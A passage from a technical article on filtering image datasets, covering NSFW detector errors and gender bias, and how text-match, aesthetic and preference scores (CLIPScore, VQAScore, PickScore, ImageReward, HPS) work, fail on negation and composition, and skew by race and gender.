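2. They divided each remaining image into patches of 50 by 50 pixels and compared the patches' average brightness. They dropped the 20% with the least variation, which were close to uniform.
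3. They dropped the 20% of the remaining images whose CLIP vectors matched their prompts least well.

This left 246,285 images. Nine people then each rated 100 different pictures from before the refinement, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average quality was 3.87 for all rated pictures and 4.00 for those that passed every step. The averages for how well the picture represented its description were 3.56 and 3.72.

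The refinement therefore brought a small improvement, but the ratings don't measure what was lost to the NSFW filter, because all the rated pictures had already passed it. The later steps may have reinforced the filter's effect. The safety checker had tended to flag smooth, muted textures, and the brightness step then removed more of the smooth ones. Prompts such as "veined muted" and "gauzy muted" had some of the lowest CLIP scores, so the last step probably removed many muted images too.

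The same checker blacked out a much smaller share of images in a dataset modelled on ImageNet. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) took 26,204 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and used their definitions as prompts. The generator made ten images for each concept, and the checker replaced 4,620 of the 262,040 images (1.76%) with black squares.

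Some of the black squares were clearly errors, including pictures for "system clock", and the filter also missed some sexual pictures. Stöckl did not recover the images behind the black squares, so the number of wrong flags is unknown. Black squares make up only 1.76% of the dataset, but each one removes a tenth of a concept's examples because each concept has only ten images.

The checker flagged about 1% of the photographs without people, 5% of Conceptual Captions, 2% of the WordNet images and up to 60% of the textures. A curator who used the rate from one of these collections to estimate the rate in another could be badly wrong.

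### NSFW images that remain

NSFW images can get past several safeguards. The 14 million images in *DiffusionDB* came from the official Stable Diffusion chat server, whose rules banned NSFW images. The generator's built-in filter blurred the images it flagged, and moderators removed others. The dataset's developers still found NSFW images in the collection, and scored every image with another detector so that users could filter by score.

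Their hand-labelled sample, which had equal numbers of flagged and unflagged images, also allows a rough estimate of how many NSFW images this detector missed. Of every 1,000 flagged images, 315 were NSFW. Recall within the sample was 97.22%, so the detector missed about 9 NSFW images for every 315 it caught, or about 9 in every 1,000 unflagged images. At that rate, it would have missed more than 100,000 NSFW images in the whole collection. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on roughly two dozen misses. Web-scraped pools have the same problem. Images from sexually explicit sites remained in CommonPool, the pool behind DataComp, after NSFW filtering.

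Detectors can miss nudity even when it is easy to see. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) manually checked a nudity detector on images chosen for their obvious nudity. The detector missed 21% and 25% of the images in two sets of real images, and 12% in a set of generated images with simpler content.

Hateful images are even harder to classify. Qu and colleagues tested Q16, the tool LAION used to tag disturbing images, and GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. Fifty-eight hateful images got past both, including tattooed swastikas and an antisemitic caricature common on message boards.

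### Why misses are measured less often

To measure false positives, a researcher needs only harmless photographs, and several large collections of these already have labels for gender, skin tone and age. Measuring misses requires NSFW images, and Leu and colleagues did not attempt it because they had no reliable labelled set and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such images.

Researchers who scrape pornography in bulk may unknowingly collect sexual images of children, which it is a crime to possess in most countries. LAION withdrew LAION-5B after investigators identified thousands of suspected cases in the dataset. Adults in pornographic pictures may never have agreed to their publication. Labelling disturbing images for long periods can also cause psychological harm, so Qu and colleagues labelled all their images themselves to avoid exposing anyone else. They share the images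 only on request and for research.

Researchers sometimes avoid labelling images by using the prompt as the label, so any image generated from a prompt for nudity counts as nudity. *ReVision* (2026) tested three vision-language models this way, all applying the same written policy, and they flagged 59%, 74% and 98% of the images meant to show nudity. But when the researchers looked at the images, many of the supposedly nude men were wearing clothes. The two models with lower scores may have been right to pass those images, and the model that scored 98% may have flagged clothed people.

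The gender gap is also harder to interpret without data on misses, because false positive rates alone are consistent with two explanations. LAION's detector may give higher scores to all pictures of women. It would then wrongly flag more harmless pictures of women and catch more of the pornographic ones, while missing more male nudity, and a separate threshold for each group could reduce the gap. Or the detector may be worse at telling safe from unsafe pictures of women, which no threshold would fix.

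### Where the errors come from

A detector learns whatever features separate the NSFW images in its training data from the safe ones, even if they have nothing to do with sex. Suppose 90% of the NSFW training images showed a woman, but only 30% of the safe ones did. The presence of a woman would then triple the odds that an image was NSFW. If an image would have scored 0.45 on its other features, her presence would raise the odds from 0.82 to 2.45, even with no more skin showing. The score would rise to 0.71, just above the threshold in the audit by Leu and colleagues.

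Nobody has published the share of women in these detectors' training sets, so this explanation remains an inference, but several findings support it. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) tested ten popular image generators, most derived from Stable Diffusion, with the single-word prompts "woman" and "man". The pictures of women were mostly nudes, while the men often wore professional clothes.

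*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion models cropped out or hid the genitals in 54% of their male nudes and 18% of their female ones, and sometimes gave men female genitals. Both results suggest that the models' training data contained more female than male nudity. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* cites a Bloomberg News finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms.

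CLIP can pass such associations on to any detector built on it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M. For about 2,000 words naming social categories, such as "sailor", they calculated how often each word appeared in captions of pictures showing women and of pictures showing men. They then measured whether each word's vector, in CLIP models trained on the same dataset, was closer to pictures of women or of men.

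A linear fit on the first measure explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the second, depending on the test pictures. This is indirect evidence about NSFW scores, because LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker use OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private, and because the social categories were mainly roles and occupations. It does show that much of CLIP's gender bias comes from which words and pictures occur together in training data.

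The Stable Diffusion checker flagged the sausages and donuts because each matched at least one of its 17 sexual concepts. Co-occurrence with women cannot explain these matches. A single vector summarises the whole picture, so a similar outline may be enough to bring a sausage close to a sexual concept. Having many concepts also creates more chances for an accidental match. If each of the 17 wrongly matched one safe image in 1,000, independently of the others, the checker would wrongly flag about 17 in 1,000. Paisley may cause errors for a similar reason, since its curved, drop-like shapes could resemble body parts, but Hoak and McDaniel did not test this.

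Textures are also very different from the captioned photographs that make up much of CLIP's training data, and detectors tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of image. Qu and colleagues compared detectors' F1 scores on sexual images from the web and from AI generators. LAION's detector scored 0.78 on web images and 0.68 on generated ones, and the Stable Diffusion checker fell from 0.83 to 0.73. The multi-headed classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, which was trained on generated images, rose from 0.69 to 0.82. This suggests that detectors do best on the kind of image they were trained on, and that generated images are not inherently harder to classify.

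Qu and colleagues noticed many painted-style images and many grids of small pictures among the sexual images that the detectors missed. To test whether style and layout were responsible, they took real unsafe photographs that the detectors had classified correctly and used Stable Diffusion to make them look increasingly like oil paintings. They also repeated each photograph in grids of four, nine and sixteen. After removing versions whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The detectors generally missed more images as the painted style grew stronger and the grids grew larger.

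The sample is small, but the problem with grids is easy to fix. Image generators often deliver several pictures as one collage, and DiffusionDB split these collages into separate images before scoring them.

Errors on unfamiliar styles are harder to fix. Riccio and colleagues trained their three detectors further on WikiArt nudes and pornography, after which all three correctly classified more than 95% of new images from those two sources. But they still wrongly flagged about 40% of the contemporary censored works, and Private Detector's false positive rate on these works rose from 21.5% to about 42%. The extra training had taught the detectors to recognise the older paintings that dominate WikiArt, and this did not help with contemporary art, much of it photographic.

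## Choosing a text-match, preference or aesthetic score

An image that passes an NSFW detector may still show the wrong thing or look bad, so curators also use other scores. CLIPScore and VQAScore estimate whether an image matches its text. PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3 are preference scores, and LAION's aesthetic predictor rates only visual appeal. A curator who selects images only for their looks can end up with attractive images that don't match their captions.

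### CLIPScore and VQAScore

CLIPScore rescales the cosine similarity between a caption's CLIP vector c and an image's CLIP vector v:

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

*CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced the measure, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 only to make the scores easier to read. In practice, the cosine runs from about 0 to 0.4, so the rescaled scores run from about 0 to 1. The order of the images stays the same, but the threshold has to be rescaled too. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) points out that some papers rescale and others don't, so typical scores are around 0.75 in some papers and 0.3 in others. LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3 applied to the plain cosine. A curator who used 0.3 on rescaled scores would accept any cosine above 0.12, and very few images would fail.

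VQAScore gives a vision-language model an image and a question such as "Does this figure show 'a dog on a beach'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the next word. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) gives the procedure in about a dozen lines of code. VQAScore is slower than CLIPScore because the model has to process each image together with its caption, whereas CLIPScore compares separate image and caption vectors that a curator can compute once and reuse.

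A VQAScore of 0.4 doesn't show which part of the caption the image doesn't match. Newer scorers therefore break the caption into several questions. *DEPICT* (2026) keeps VQAScore's question as part of its score and adds questions generated from the prompt. A model answers each added question once from the image and once from the prompt, and the score depends on whether the two answers agree.

### The aesthetic predictor

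LAION's aesthetic predictor is a linear model that multiplies each number in an image's CLIP vector by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, and that the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) traces the ratings to two collections, one of photographs and one of generated pictures.

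People rated single images, so a score of 6 from the aesthetic predictor roughly means that those people would have given the image a 6. A fixed cutoff, such as the 5.5 in *Fine-T2I*, is therefore easier to justify for this predictor than for a preference score.

### How preference models turn choices into scores

Preference models learn from comparisons. People look at two or more images for the same prompt and choose or rank them, and training adjusts the model until its scores predict those decisions. The link between scores and decisions is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If images A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

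P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, provide real numbers to try. They used several preference models to score two generated portraits with the same structure, and PickScore gave them 20.52 and 20.03. The difference is 0.49, so

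P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.49)) = 1 / (1 + 0.61) ≈ 0.62.

PickScore therefore predicts that people would choose the first portrait about 62% of the time. During training, the model's penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the image the person chose. The penalty would be 0.48 if the person had chosen the first portrait and 0.97 if they had chosen the second. Training reduces the penalty by raising the chosen image's score relative to the other's.

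The four models compute the score s in different ways:

- **PickScore** is a large CLIP model with further training on people's choices. It multiplies the text and image vectors entry by entry, adds up the results and scales the sum by a learned number T. T is about 100 in CLIP, which is why PickScores tend to be around 20.
- **HPSv2** has the same design but learned from other people's choices.
- **ImageReward** starts from BLIP, a vision-language model that combines text and image features before a small network reduces them to one number.
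- **HPSv3** starts from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It outputs an average score and a measure of uncertainty for each image.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) treats each image's score as uncertain because annotators make mistakes and disagree. This moves the predicted probability that one image is preferred to another towards 50%. If one image leads by 2 points on average but each score has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that it is preferred falls from 88% to about 82%. Including uncertainty raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on one test set but by less than 1 percentage point on the other three.

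Gaps between scores are not comparable across models. ImageReward gave the two portraits 0.79 and 0.51, which implies a 57% probability that the first is preferred. A later release of HPSv2 gave them 0.30 and 0.26. Putting those scores straight into the formula gives 51%, but HPSv2 divides the similarity by a learned temperature during training. With a temperature of 0.01, a typical value for CLIP, the gap becomes 4 and the probability about 98%.

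### Why the scale has no natural zero

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. An ImageReward score of 0 therefore doesn't separate good images from bad ones, and a negative score doesn't mean that people disliked the image.

Comparing scores across prompts is also risky. Both images in a training pair share a prompt, so the model could add 3 points to every picture of a castle and subtract 2 from every picture of a chair without increasing its training loss. A castle picture that scores 21 may then be a worse example of its subject than a chair picture that scores 19. Real models probably don't drift this far, since they tend to treat similar prompts similarly, but training doesn't prevent it.

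Average preference scores differ between subjects. Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to score images from the generator FLUX.1-dev for 1,000 prompts in each of twelve categories. Pictures of characters averaged 11.70 and designs averaged 9.39. FLUX may be better at drawing characters, or HPSv3 may give characters higher scores regardless of quality. Either way, a fixed cutoff of 10.5 would probably remove a larger share of the designs. Preference scores are safest for ranking images generated from the same prompt, which is the task the models learned.

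### The people behind the scores

Each preference model reflects the instructions its annotators received. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used a free web app where people typed a prompt and saw two generated images. The app told them to click the one they personally preferred, though they could also declare a tie. It then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and repeated this until the user changed the prompt. The users knew what picture they wanted, which hired annotators can only guess from the prompt.

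By the time of publication, the app had collected 968,965 comparisons from 6,394 users. PickScore was trained on a filtered version with 583,747 training examples. Some prompts were greatly over-represented because people kept clicking through new images for the same idea. Wu and colleagues calculated that the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appeared more than 50 times accounted for 34.9% of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues compensated by giving each example less weight the more often its prompt occurred.

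PickScore's creators tried to keep NSFW content out of its training dataset by blocking prompts with certain phrases and banning users who generated such images, but they acknowledged that some remained. A later study, *Concept2Concept* (Abdel Magid et al.), examined the concepts in the dataset and found child sexual abuse material. Anyone who downloads the images to retrain or audit the model therefore risks possessing illegal material. A curator can use PickScore without the dataset, because the trained model is a separate download. Researchers still use the dataset, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) drew on choices by 631 of its most active users to model individual tastes.

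For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave annotators from a data-labelling company 4 to 9 images for each of nearly 9,000 prompts from DiffusionDB. Following written rules, the annotators rated every image from 1 to 7 for text match and for fidelity, meaning realistic and attractive pictures without errors such as extra legs. They marked sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content, and then ranked the images. Fidelity and harmlessness usually took priority over text match, and an image that followed the prompt more closely but was more offensive was supposed to rank lower. Nudity was acceptable if the prompt called for art, but not in pictures of real people. A low ImageReward score can therefore reflect a mismatch, a deformed hand or nudity, and the number doesn't show which.

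For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues combined text match, image quality and personal taste. They used a language model to remove style words from DiffusionDB prompts, because 28.5% of the prompts mentioned the art website ArtStation. They then hired 57 people, who made 798,090 comparisons. These annotators were told to choose the better-looking image when the other was badly distorted, even if the distorted one matched the prompt better. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", they were supposed to prefer a clean picture of a cat with elf ears to a blurred and malformed cat with horns. Text match mainly served to decide between images of similar appeal.

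Ma and colleagues expanded this collection for HPSv3 with images from newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, considering looks, text match and overall coherence without a fixed rule for weighing them. Only pairs with strong agreement went into training. The team also added choices made by Midjourney users.

### How well the scores predict people's choices

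Ma and colleagues tested the scores on comparisons from four collections. The figures are the percentage of correct predictions:

| Score | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward data | HPSv3 data | HPSv2 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 60.8 | 57.1 | 48.6 | 65.1 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 76.8 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 58.6 | 74.0 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 65.6 | 79.8 |
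| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 76.9 | 85.4 |

The aesthetic predictor did better than CLIP and ImageReward on the HPSv2 data without using the prompt. This suggests that the annotators' choices depended heavily on how the images looked, as one would expect from their instructions. But on Pick-a-Pic it did no better than guessing, which scores 56.8% there because ties earn half a point. This means Pick-a-Pic users' preferences did not simply match what LAION's raters had found beautiful.

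Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's score of 70.5% superhuman because people scored 68.0% on the same test. But the test had only 500 examples, so the 2.5-point gap could easily be chance. The people tested were also friends and colleagues of the researchers and had to guess what the original users wanted. Preferences also vary between people. Two of ImageReward's annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs, which leaves little room for any model to do better on that data.

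### Four ways to filter by score

Black and colleagues' simplest filter gives an image a weight of 1 if its score r is at least a threshold C, and 0 otherwise. They also describe a softer version that keeps every image and weights it in proportion to exp(βr). With β set to 1, an image that scores 2 points higher than another counts about seven times as much in training.

Other filters depend on an image's rank. Suppose a curator generates four images for each of three prompts and gets these invented preference scores:

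- portrait of a queen: 21.9, 21.4, 21.0, 20.6
- wooden chair: 20.4, 20.1, 19.8, 19.5
- wiring diagram: 19.2, 18.9, 18.7, 18.1

The choice of filter decides which subjects remain in the dataset:

| Rule | Queens kept | Chairs kept | Diagrams kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cutoff: 20 or more | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Top third of the whole pool | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop the lowest quarter for each prompt | 3 | 3 | 3 |
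| Best of four for each prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An absolute cutoff is easy to apply to new images, but it is hard to predict how many will remain. Keeping a fixed share, as DataComp did with the top 30% by CLIP similarity, sets the size of the dataset in advance. Both rules compare images across prompts, so they can remove a subject completely.

Ranking within groups avoids this. When Ma and colleagues selected photographs for the HPSv3 data, they kept the top 10% by aesthetic score in each category, because pictures of products tend to score low. Hoak and McDaniel similarly dropped the 20% of their textures with the lowest CLIP scores in each class. This protects whole categories but not the groups within them. If portraits of older people score lower than those of younger people, a filter that ranks all portraits together will still remove a larger share of the older group.

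Best-of-N selection works only for generated images, since a web image usually comes with just one caption. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and used several scores to select the best image for each prompt. People preferred PickScore's selection to CLIP's in 71.3% of comparisons, to the aesthetic predictor's in 85.1%, and to a single random image from the plain prompt in 71.4%. PickScore's selection won more often against the aesthetic predictor's than against the random image, which suggests that selecting by aesthetic score alone was worse than picking an image at random.

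Best of N also keeps one image even if all N are bad. ImageReward's annotators found malformed bodies in 21% of images. Such faults tend to cluster in difficult prompts, so the share of prompts with malformed bodies in all four images is probably higher than the roughly 0.2% (0.21⁴) expected if faults were independent. Applying a minimum text-match score after the selection can remove some of the prompts for which every image failed.

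Some curators keep the worst image as well as the best, to train a model on what to avoid as well as what to prefer. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Follow-Your-Preference* with models that fill in missing parts of pictures. They generated 16 candidates for each task and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. GPT-4 then rated the trained models' results. On the main test, the rating for a model called BrushNet rose from 79.4 before training to 82.7 with pairs chosen by PickScore. It was 79.7 with CLIPScore and 78.9 with VQAScore, about the same as with randomly chosen pairs. Candidates for the same task probably matched the text about equally well, and so differed little in their text-match scores. HPSv2 gave the best result for a second model, so the most useful preference score can depend on the generator.

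### Appeal and faithfulness

A preference score is a poor substitute for a text-match score when the details of the prompt matter. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the preference scores PickScore and HPSv3 with a faithfulness checklist. A language model turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answers them from the image. The checklist score is the share of "yes" answers.

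Some questions depend on others. For "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", the checklist might ask whether there is a bicycle, whether it is red, whether there is a door, whether it is blue, and whether the bicycle leans against it. If the image has no bicycle, the questions about its colour and position count as "no". An image of a blue door alone would get 2 out of 5, or 0.4. Without this rule, a vision-language model might answer "yes" to the colour question because of a red wall. The model the team chose correctly answered 91.9% of 1,810 questions that a person had labelled.

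Ban and colleagues then trained image generators to maximise one score at a time. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score by 33% and lowered its faithfulness by about 14%. The 33% is hard to interpret because the HPSv3 scale has no natural zero. The fall in faithfulness is meaningful as a percentage because the checklist used to measure it does have a real zero. Training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore lowered faithfulness by only 1.1%. Training it on PickScore and the checklist together raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%.

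They conclude that PickScore mainly measures appeal, and they attribute this to both the open-ended human choices it was trained on and CLIP's limited grasp of how the parts of a prompt fit together. This is only indirect evidence about filtering, because training a model to raise a score optimizes that score much more strongly than selecting from existing images does. But it agrees with the 2023 observation by Kirstain and colleagues that PickScore often chose a prettier image than CLIP did, sometimes one that matched the prompt less well.

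PickScore does take the prompt into account, however. In the best-of-100 experiment, 90.5% of its choices had a higher CLIP text-match score than the aesthetic predictor's choices. But it was trained on pairs in which both images came from the same prompt, so few of the images were unrelated to the text. Kirstain and colleagues tried adding images from other prompts as wrong answers, but dropped them because accuracy fell to 65.2%. PickScore is therefore a questionable choice for web images, where a caption may be a file name or describe a different picture. CLIP, by contrast, was trained to distinguish true captions from false ones.

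| Purpose | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Removing web images with unrelated captions | CLIPScore |
| Checking generated images against short prompts | VQAScore |
| Checking long prompts with many details | A checklist |
| Choosing the most appealing image for one prompt | PickScore or HPSv3 |
| Choosing among images that may be deformed or offensive | ImageReward, after an NSFW detector |
| Finding attractive photographs without usable captions | The aesthetic predictor |

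A curator who wants images that are both faithful and appealing can use one score to remove those that don match their text, then another to choose the most appealing of the rest. Adding raw scores is a mistake because a model with widely spread scores would dominate the sum. Shen and colleagues instead ranked the candidates with each of nine models and averaged the ranks. Ban and colleagues subtracted each score's average for the prompt and divided by its standard deviation before adding, which makes a PickScore near 20 comparable with a checklist score between 0 and 1.

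## What text-match and preference scores get wrong

Combining scores helps only if each one measures what the curator wants it to measure. A text-match score can be high despite a mismatch that any person would spot, and a preference score can depend on the race, gender or looks of the people in a picture.

### Word order, attributes and small details

CLIP usually gives low scores to captions that have nothing to do with the image. It is much worse at distinguishing "a red cube and a blue ball" from "a blue cube and a red ball". In training, the true caption competes with captions that mostly describe other things, so the words "cube" and "ball" are usually enough to identify it, regardless of which colour goes with which object. Researchers therefore compare CLIP to a "bag of words", an unordered list of the things a caption mentions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally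 but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the problem to how image and text vectors are compared, rather than to either kind of vector alone.

The best-known test of this weakness is Winoground (2022). Each item has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A scorer passes an item if it scores both correct pairings higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass one time in six. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance on Winoground and are also unreliable at counting.

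Newer scorers do much better. In *CROC*, Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025) found that a scorer built on ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, passed 8% of the items, while VQAScore passed 46%. In the tests for *DEPICT*, a newer vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, passed 75.5% when given VQAScore's question. The gain came from the newer model, since the method was the same.

A larger test from *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) is harder to interpret because a model can reject some of the wrong captions without seeing the image. The test checks whether a model chooses the right caption over a rearranged one, such as "the grass is eating the horse", which is implausible even without the picture. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) reports that a standard CLIP model chose correctly 63% of the time when the rearranged caption swapped attributes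 and 59% when it swapped the parties to a relation. Guessing gives 50%. A captioning model in the same table scored 84% and 86% without receiving any image.

*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) retrained CLIP and raised its score on this test by 14.4 percentage points for relations and 5.8 for attributes. Some of that gain could come from the model getting better at recognizing plausible sentences. This shortcut helps less on Winoground, where each caption in a pair correctly describes one of the two images.

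Leiter and colleagues built a test from pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as "a red ring finger" and "a red thumb". They generated 100 images for each prompt, and one person removed the images that didn't fit the prompt, which left about 24,000. The pairs covered eight categories, including counting, spatial relations, actions and body parts. Every open-source scorer they tested failed on at least 24% of the body-part cases. BVQA, an older scorer based on questions about the image, did worse than guessing on spatial relations such as "left of".

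The CLIP-like scorers were worse at choosing the right image for a fixed prompt, which is the task in best-of-N selection, than at choosing the right prompt for a fixed image. On the image task, PickScore, BVQA and the CLIP-like scorers each averaged at most 70% correct, where guessing gives 50%. VQAScore and a scorer the team trained each averaged at least 85%.

Agreement with human ratings follows the same order. On GenAI-Bench, a collection of rated images, *DEPICT* reports rank correlations of 0.17 for CLIPScore, 0.35 for PickScore and 0.55 for the original VQAScore. VQAScore reached 0.70 with Qwen3.5-27B.

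### Negation

Captions mostly describe what a picture contains. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions in pretraining data include a negation, so CLIP has had few examples to learn from. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) give the example query "a plain blue shirt with no logos" in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. CLIP typically fails to register the "no", so the word "logos" may bring the query closer to images of shirts with logos.

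Checklists can fail on negation for a different reason. If a checklist always expects the answer "yes", it may ask "Are there logos?" about the plain shirt and count the correct answer, "no", as a failure. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced a multiple-choice test in which the captions differ only in what they affirm or deny. *DEPICT* ran several scoring methods on it, all with Qwen3.5-27B. VQAScore chose correctly 84.7% of the time, but a checklist that always expected "yes" did so 19.1% of the time, which is below chance. Answering the same questions from both the image and the caption, then comparing the answers, raised accuracy to 88.3%.

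The checklist from Ban and colleagues also counts "yes" answers, so it can check that the shirt has no logos only if the language model writes a question such as "Is the shirt free of logos?" Vision-language models tend to answer negative questions less accurately.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on 600 generated images. The prompts contained up to two positive and two negated statements, such as "a non-wooden bench", and an image without a bench counted as wrong. Three people judged each image. The table uses Kendall's tau to compare the scorers' rankings of the images with the human ranking. A value of 100 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the order tends to be reversed.

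| Scorer | One positive statement | One negated statement | All 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 38.5 | −1.3 | 13.1 |
| ImageReward | 20.5 | −11.1 | 18.6 |
| PickScore | 49.1 | −1.9 | 27.7 |
| HPSv2 | 38.3 | 20.7 | 22.3 |
| VQAScore | 36.5 | 50.2 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, one question per requirement | 66.8 | 66.8 | 63.3 |

The first two columns cover only 90 images each, so any single figure in them could be off by about 16 points. But all six similarity and preference scores in the study dropped when the prompt's only statement was negated. One of the six was a version of CLIP retrained on negated captions, which reached only 16.6 overall.

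Qwen3-VL-32B did best when it was asked "Is the bench wooden?" and "no" counted as the right answer. All eight vision-language models tested agreed less with people about which images were correct when the question was "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead.

The same counts give each scorer's error rates as a filter. People accepted 206 of the 600 images and rejected 394. VQAScore, with one question per requirement, would have discarded 72 of the accepted images (35%) and kept 62 of the rejected ones (16%). Qwen3-VL-32B would have discarded 18% of the accepted images and kept 8% of the rejected ones. The team's own scorer, which uses object detectors and geometric rules, would have discarded 15% and kept 12%, using a tenth of the memory Qwen3-VL-32B needed. Its error rates are slightly optimistic because the team had set some of its rules using 140 of the same images.

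These prompts were difficult by design. A scorer has far fewer chances to fail on a web caption such as "dog on a beach" than on the long, precise prompts used in some generated datasets. A curator who filters those datasets with CLIPScore may keep many images with the wrong colours or positions, believing that the filter has checked for these errors.

### Matched pictures of different people

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP give different scores to similar pictures of different people. They used three collections of matched image sets. The pictures in each set show nearly the same face or scene, but the person's apparent race or gender changes. Earrings, facial hair or background details sometimes change too.

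The team scored the pictures against prompts such as "A photo of a competent person", "A photo of a dishonest person" and "A photo of a nurse". For each scorer, collection and prompt, they then fitted a linear regression:

s ≈ β₀ + β₁ρ + β₂γ + β₃(ρ × γ).

Here s is the score, ρ is race and γ is gender. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ measure the separate effects of race and gender, and β₃ measures any additional effect of a combination, such as being both Black and female. The team rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a β₂ of 0.3 for the nurse prompt would mean that pictures of women scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than pictures of men. If a score measured only image quality and text match, all three coefficients should be close to zero.

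Prompts about occupations produced the largest gender gaps in scores, making up an average of 27.4 of the 30 most affected prompts across the scorers. The gaps tended to follow the American labour market, with faces scoring higher for jobs done mostly by people of the same gender. However, men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs in which women are the majority, while the reverse did not happen.

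The gaps were smaller in a collection that showed people at work, perhaps because a uniform or a hospital ward gives the scorer something besides the face to match with the prompt. Each coefficient was tested only at the usual 5% significance level, so with this many prompts some would pass by chance, although chance would not produce the match with employment figures.

Race also affected the rankings. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest", so the higher scores for White people cannot simply reflect an association with good qualities. VQAScore, by contrast, ranked pictures of White people highest for positive words and much lower for negative ones. CLIP usually ranked pictures of Black people last.

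A best-of-four filter for "a photo of a pilot" would therefore tend to keep male pilots whenever the four candidates included both men and women, even though it ranks images only against others from the same prompt.

### Optimising an image for its score

Abdel Magid and colleagues also changed images to raise their scores. They used a method called ReNO, which repeatedly adjusts an image generator's random starting noise to increase the score. They ran 100 adjustments per image with three fast generators.

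The first set of prompts named a gender and sometimes a race and an activity, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that the Freepik classifier labelled NSFW by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. With one generator, the overall rise was 25 points. The images showed more nudity and sexualised poses, although the prompts included neither.

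Part of the difference could come from the NSFW classifier, because its own gender bias is unknown. But the team also measured bare skin, excluding the face, as a share of the visible person. That share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so the gap does not depend on the classifier alone.

The second set of prompts named only an occupation and a setting, such as a doctor working in a hospital. The generators produced few non-White people for these prompts, so the team first searched for starting noise that gave, for example, an Asian female doctor. They then optimised the image and used CLIP to compare the result with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender.

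| Optimising for | Non-White subjects classified as White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

For Black subjects, the figure was over 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, according to the same classification.

The starting images were unusual for these generators, so almost any change to the noise might have returned them to the generators' typical output, a White person. To test this, the team also minimised the scores, and non-White subjects mostly kept their classification. This suggests that maximising the scores caused much of the change, though CLIP's race classifications are questionable given its own biases.

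The 19 points and the 80% are not estimates of how much filtering would increase NSFW images or reduce the number of Black subjects. Optimisation has a much stronger effect than a single filtering pass, because each of its 100 steps creates a new image with a higher score, while a filter can only choose among existing images. If none of four candidates is sexualised, filtering with PickScore cannot select a sexualised one.

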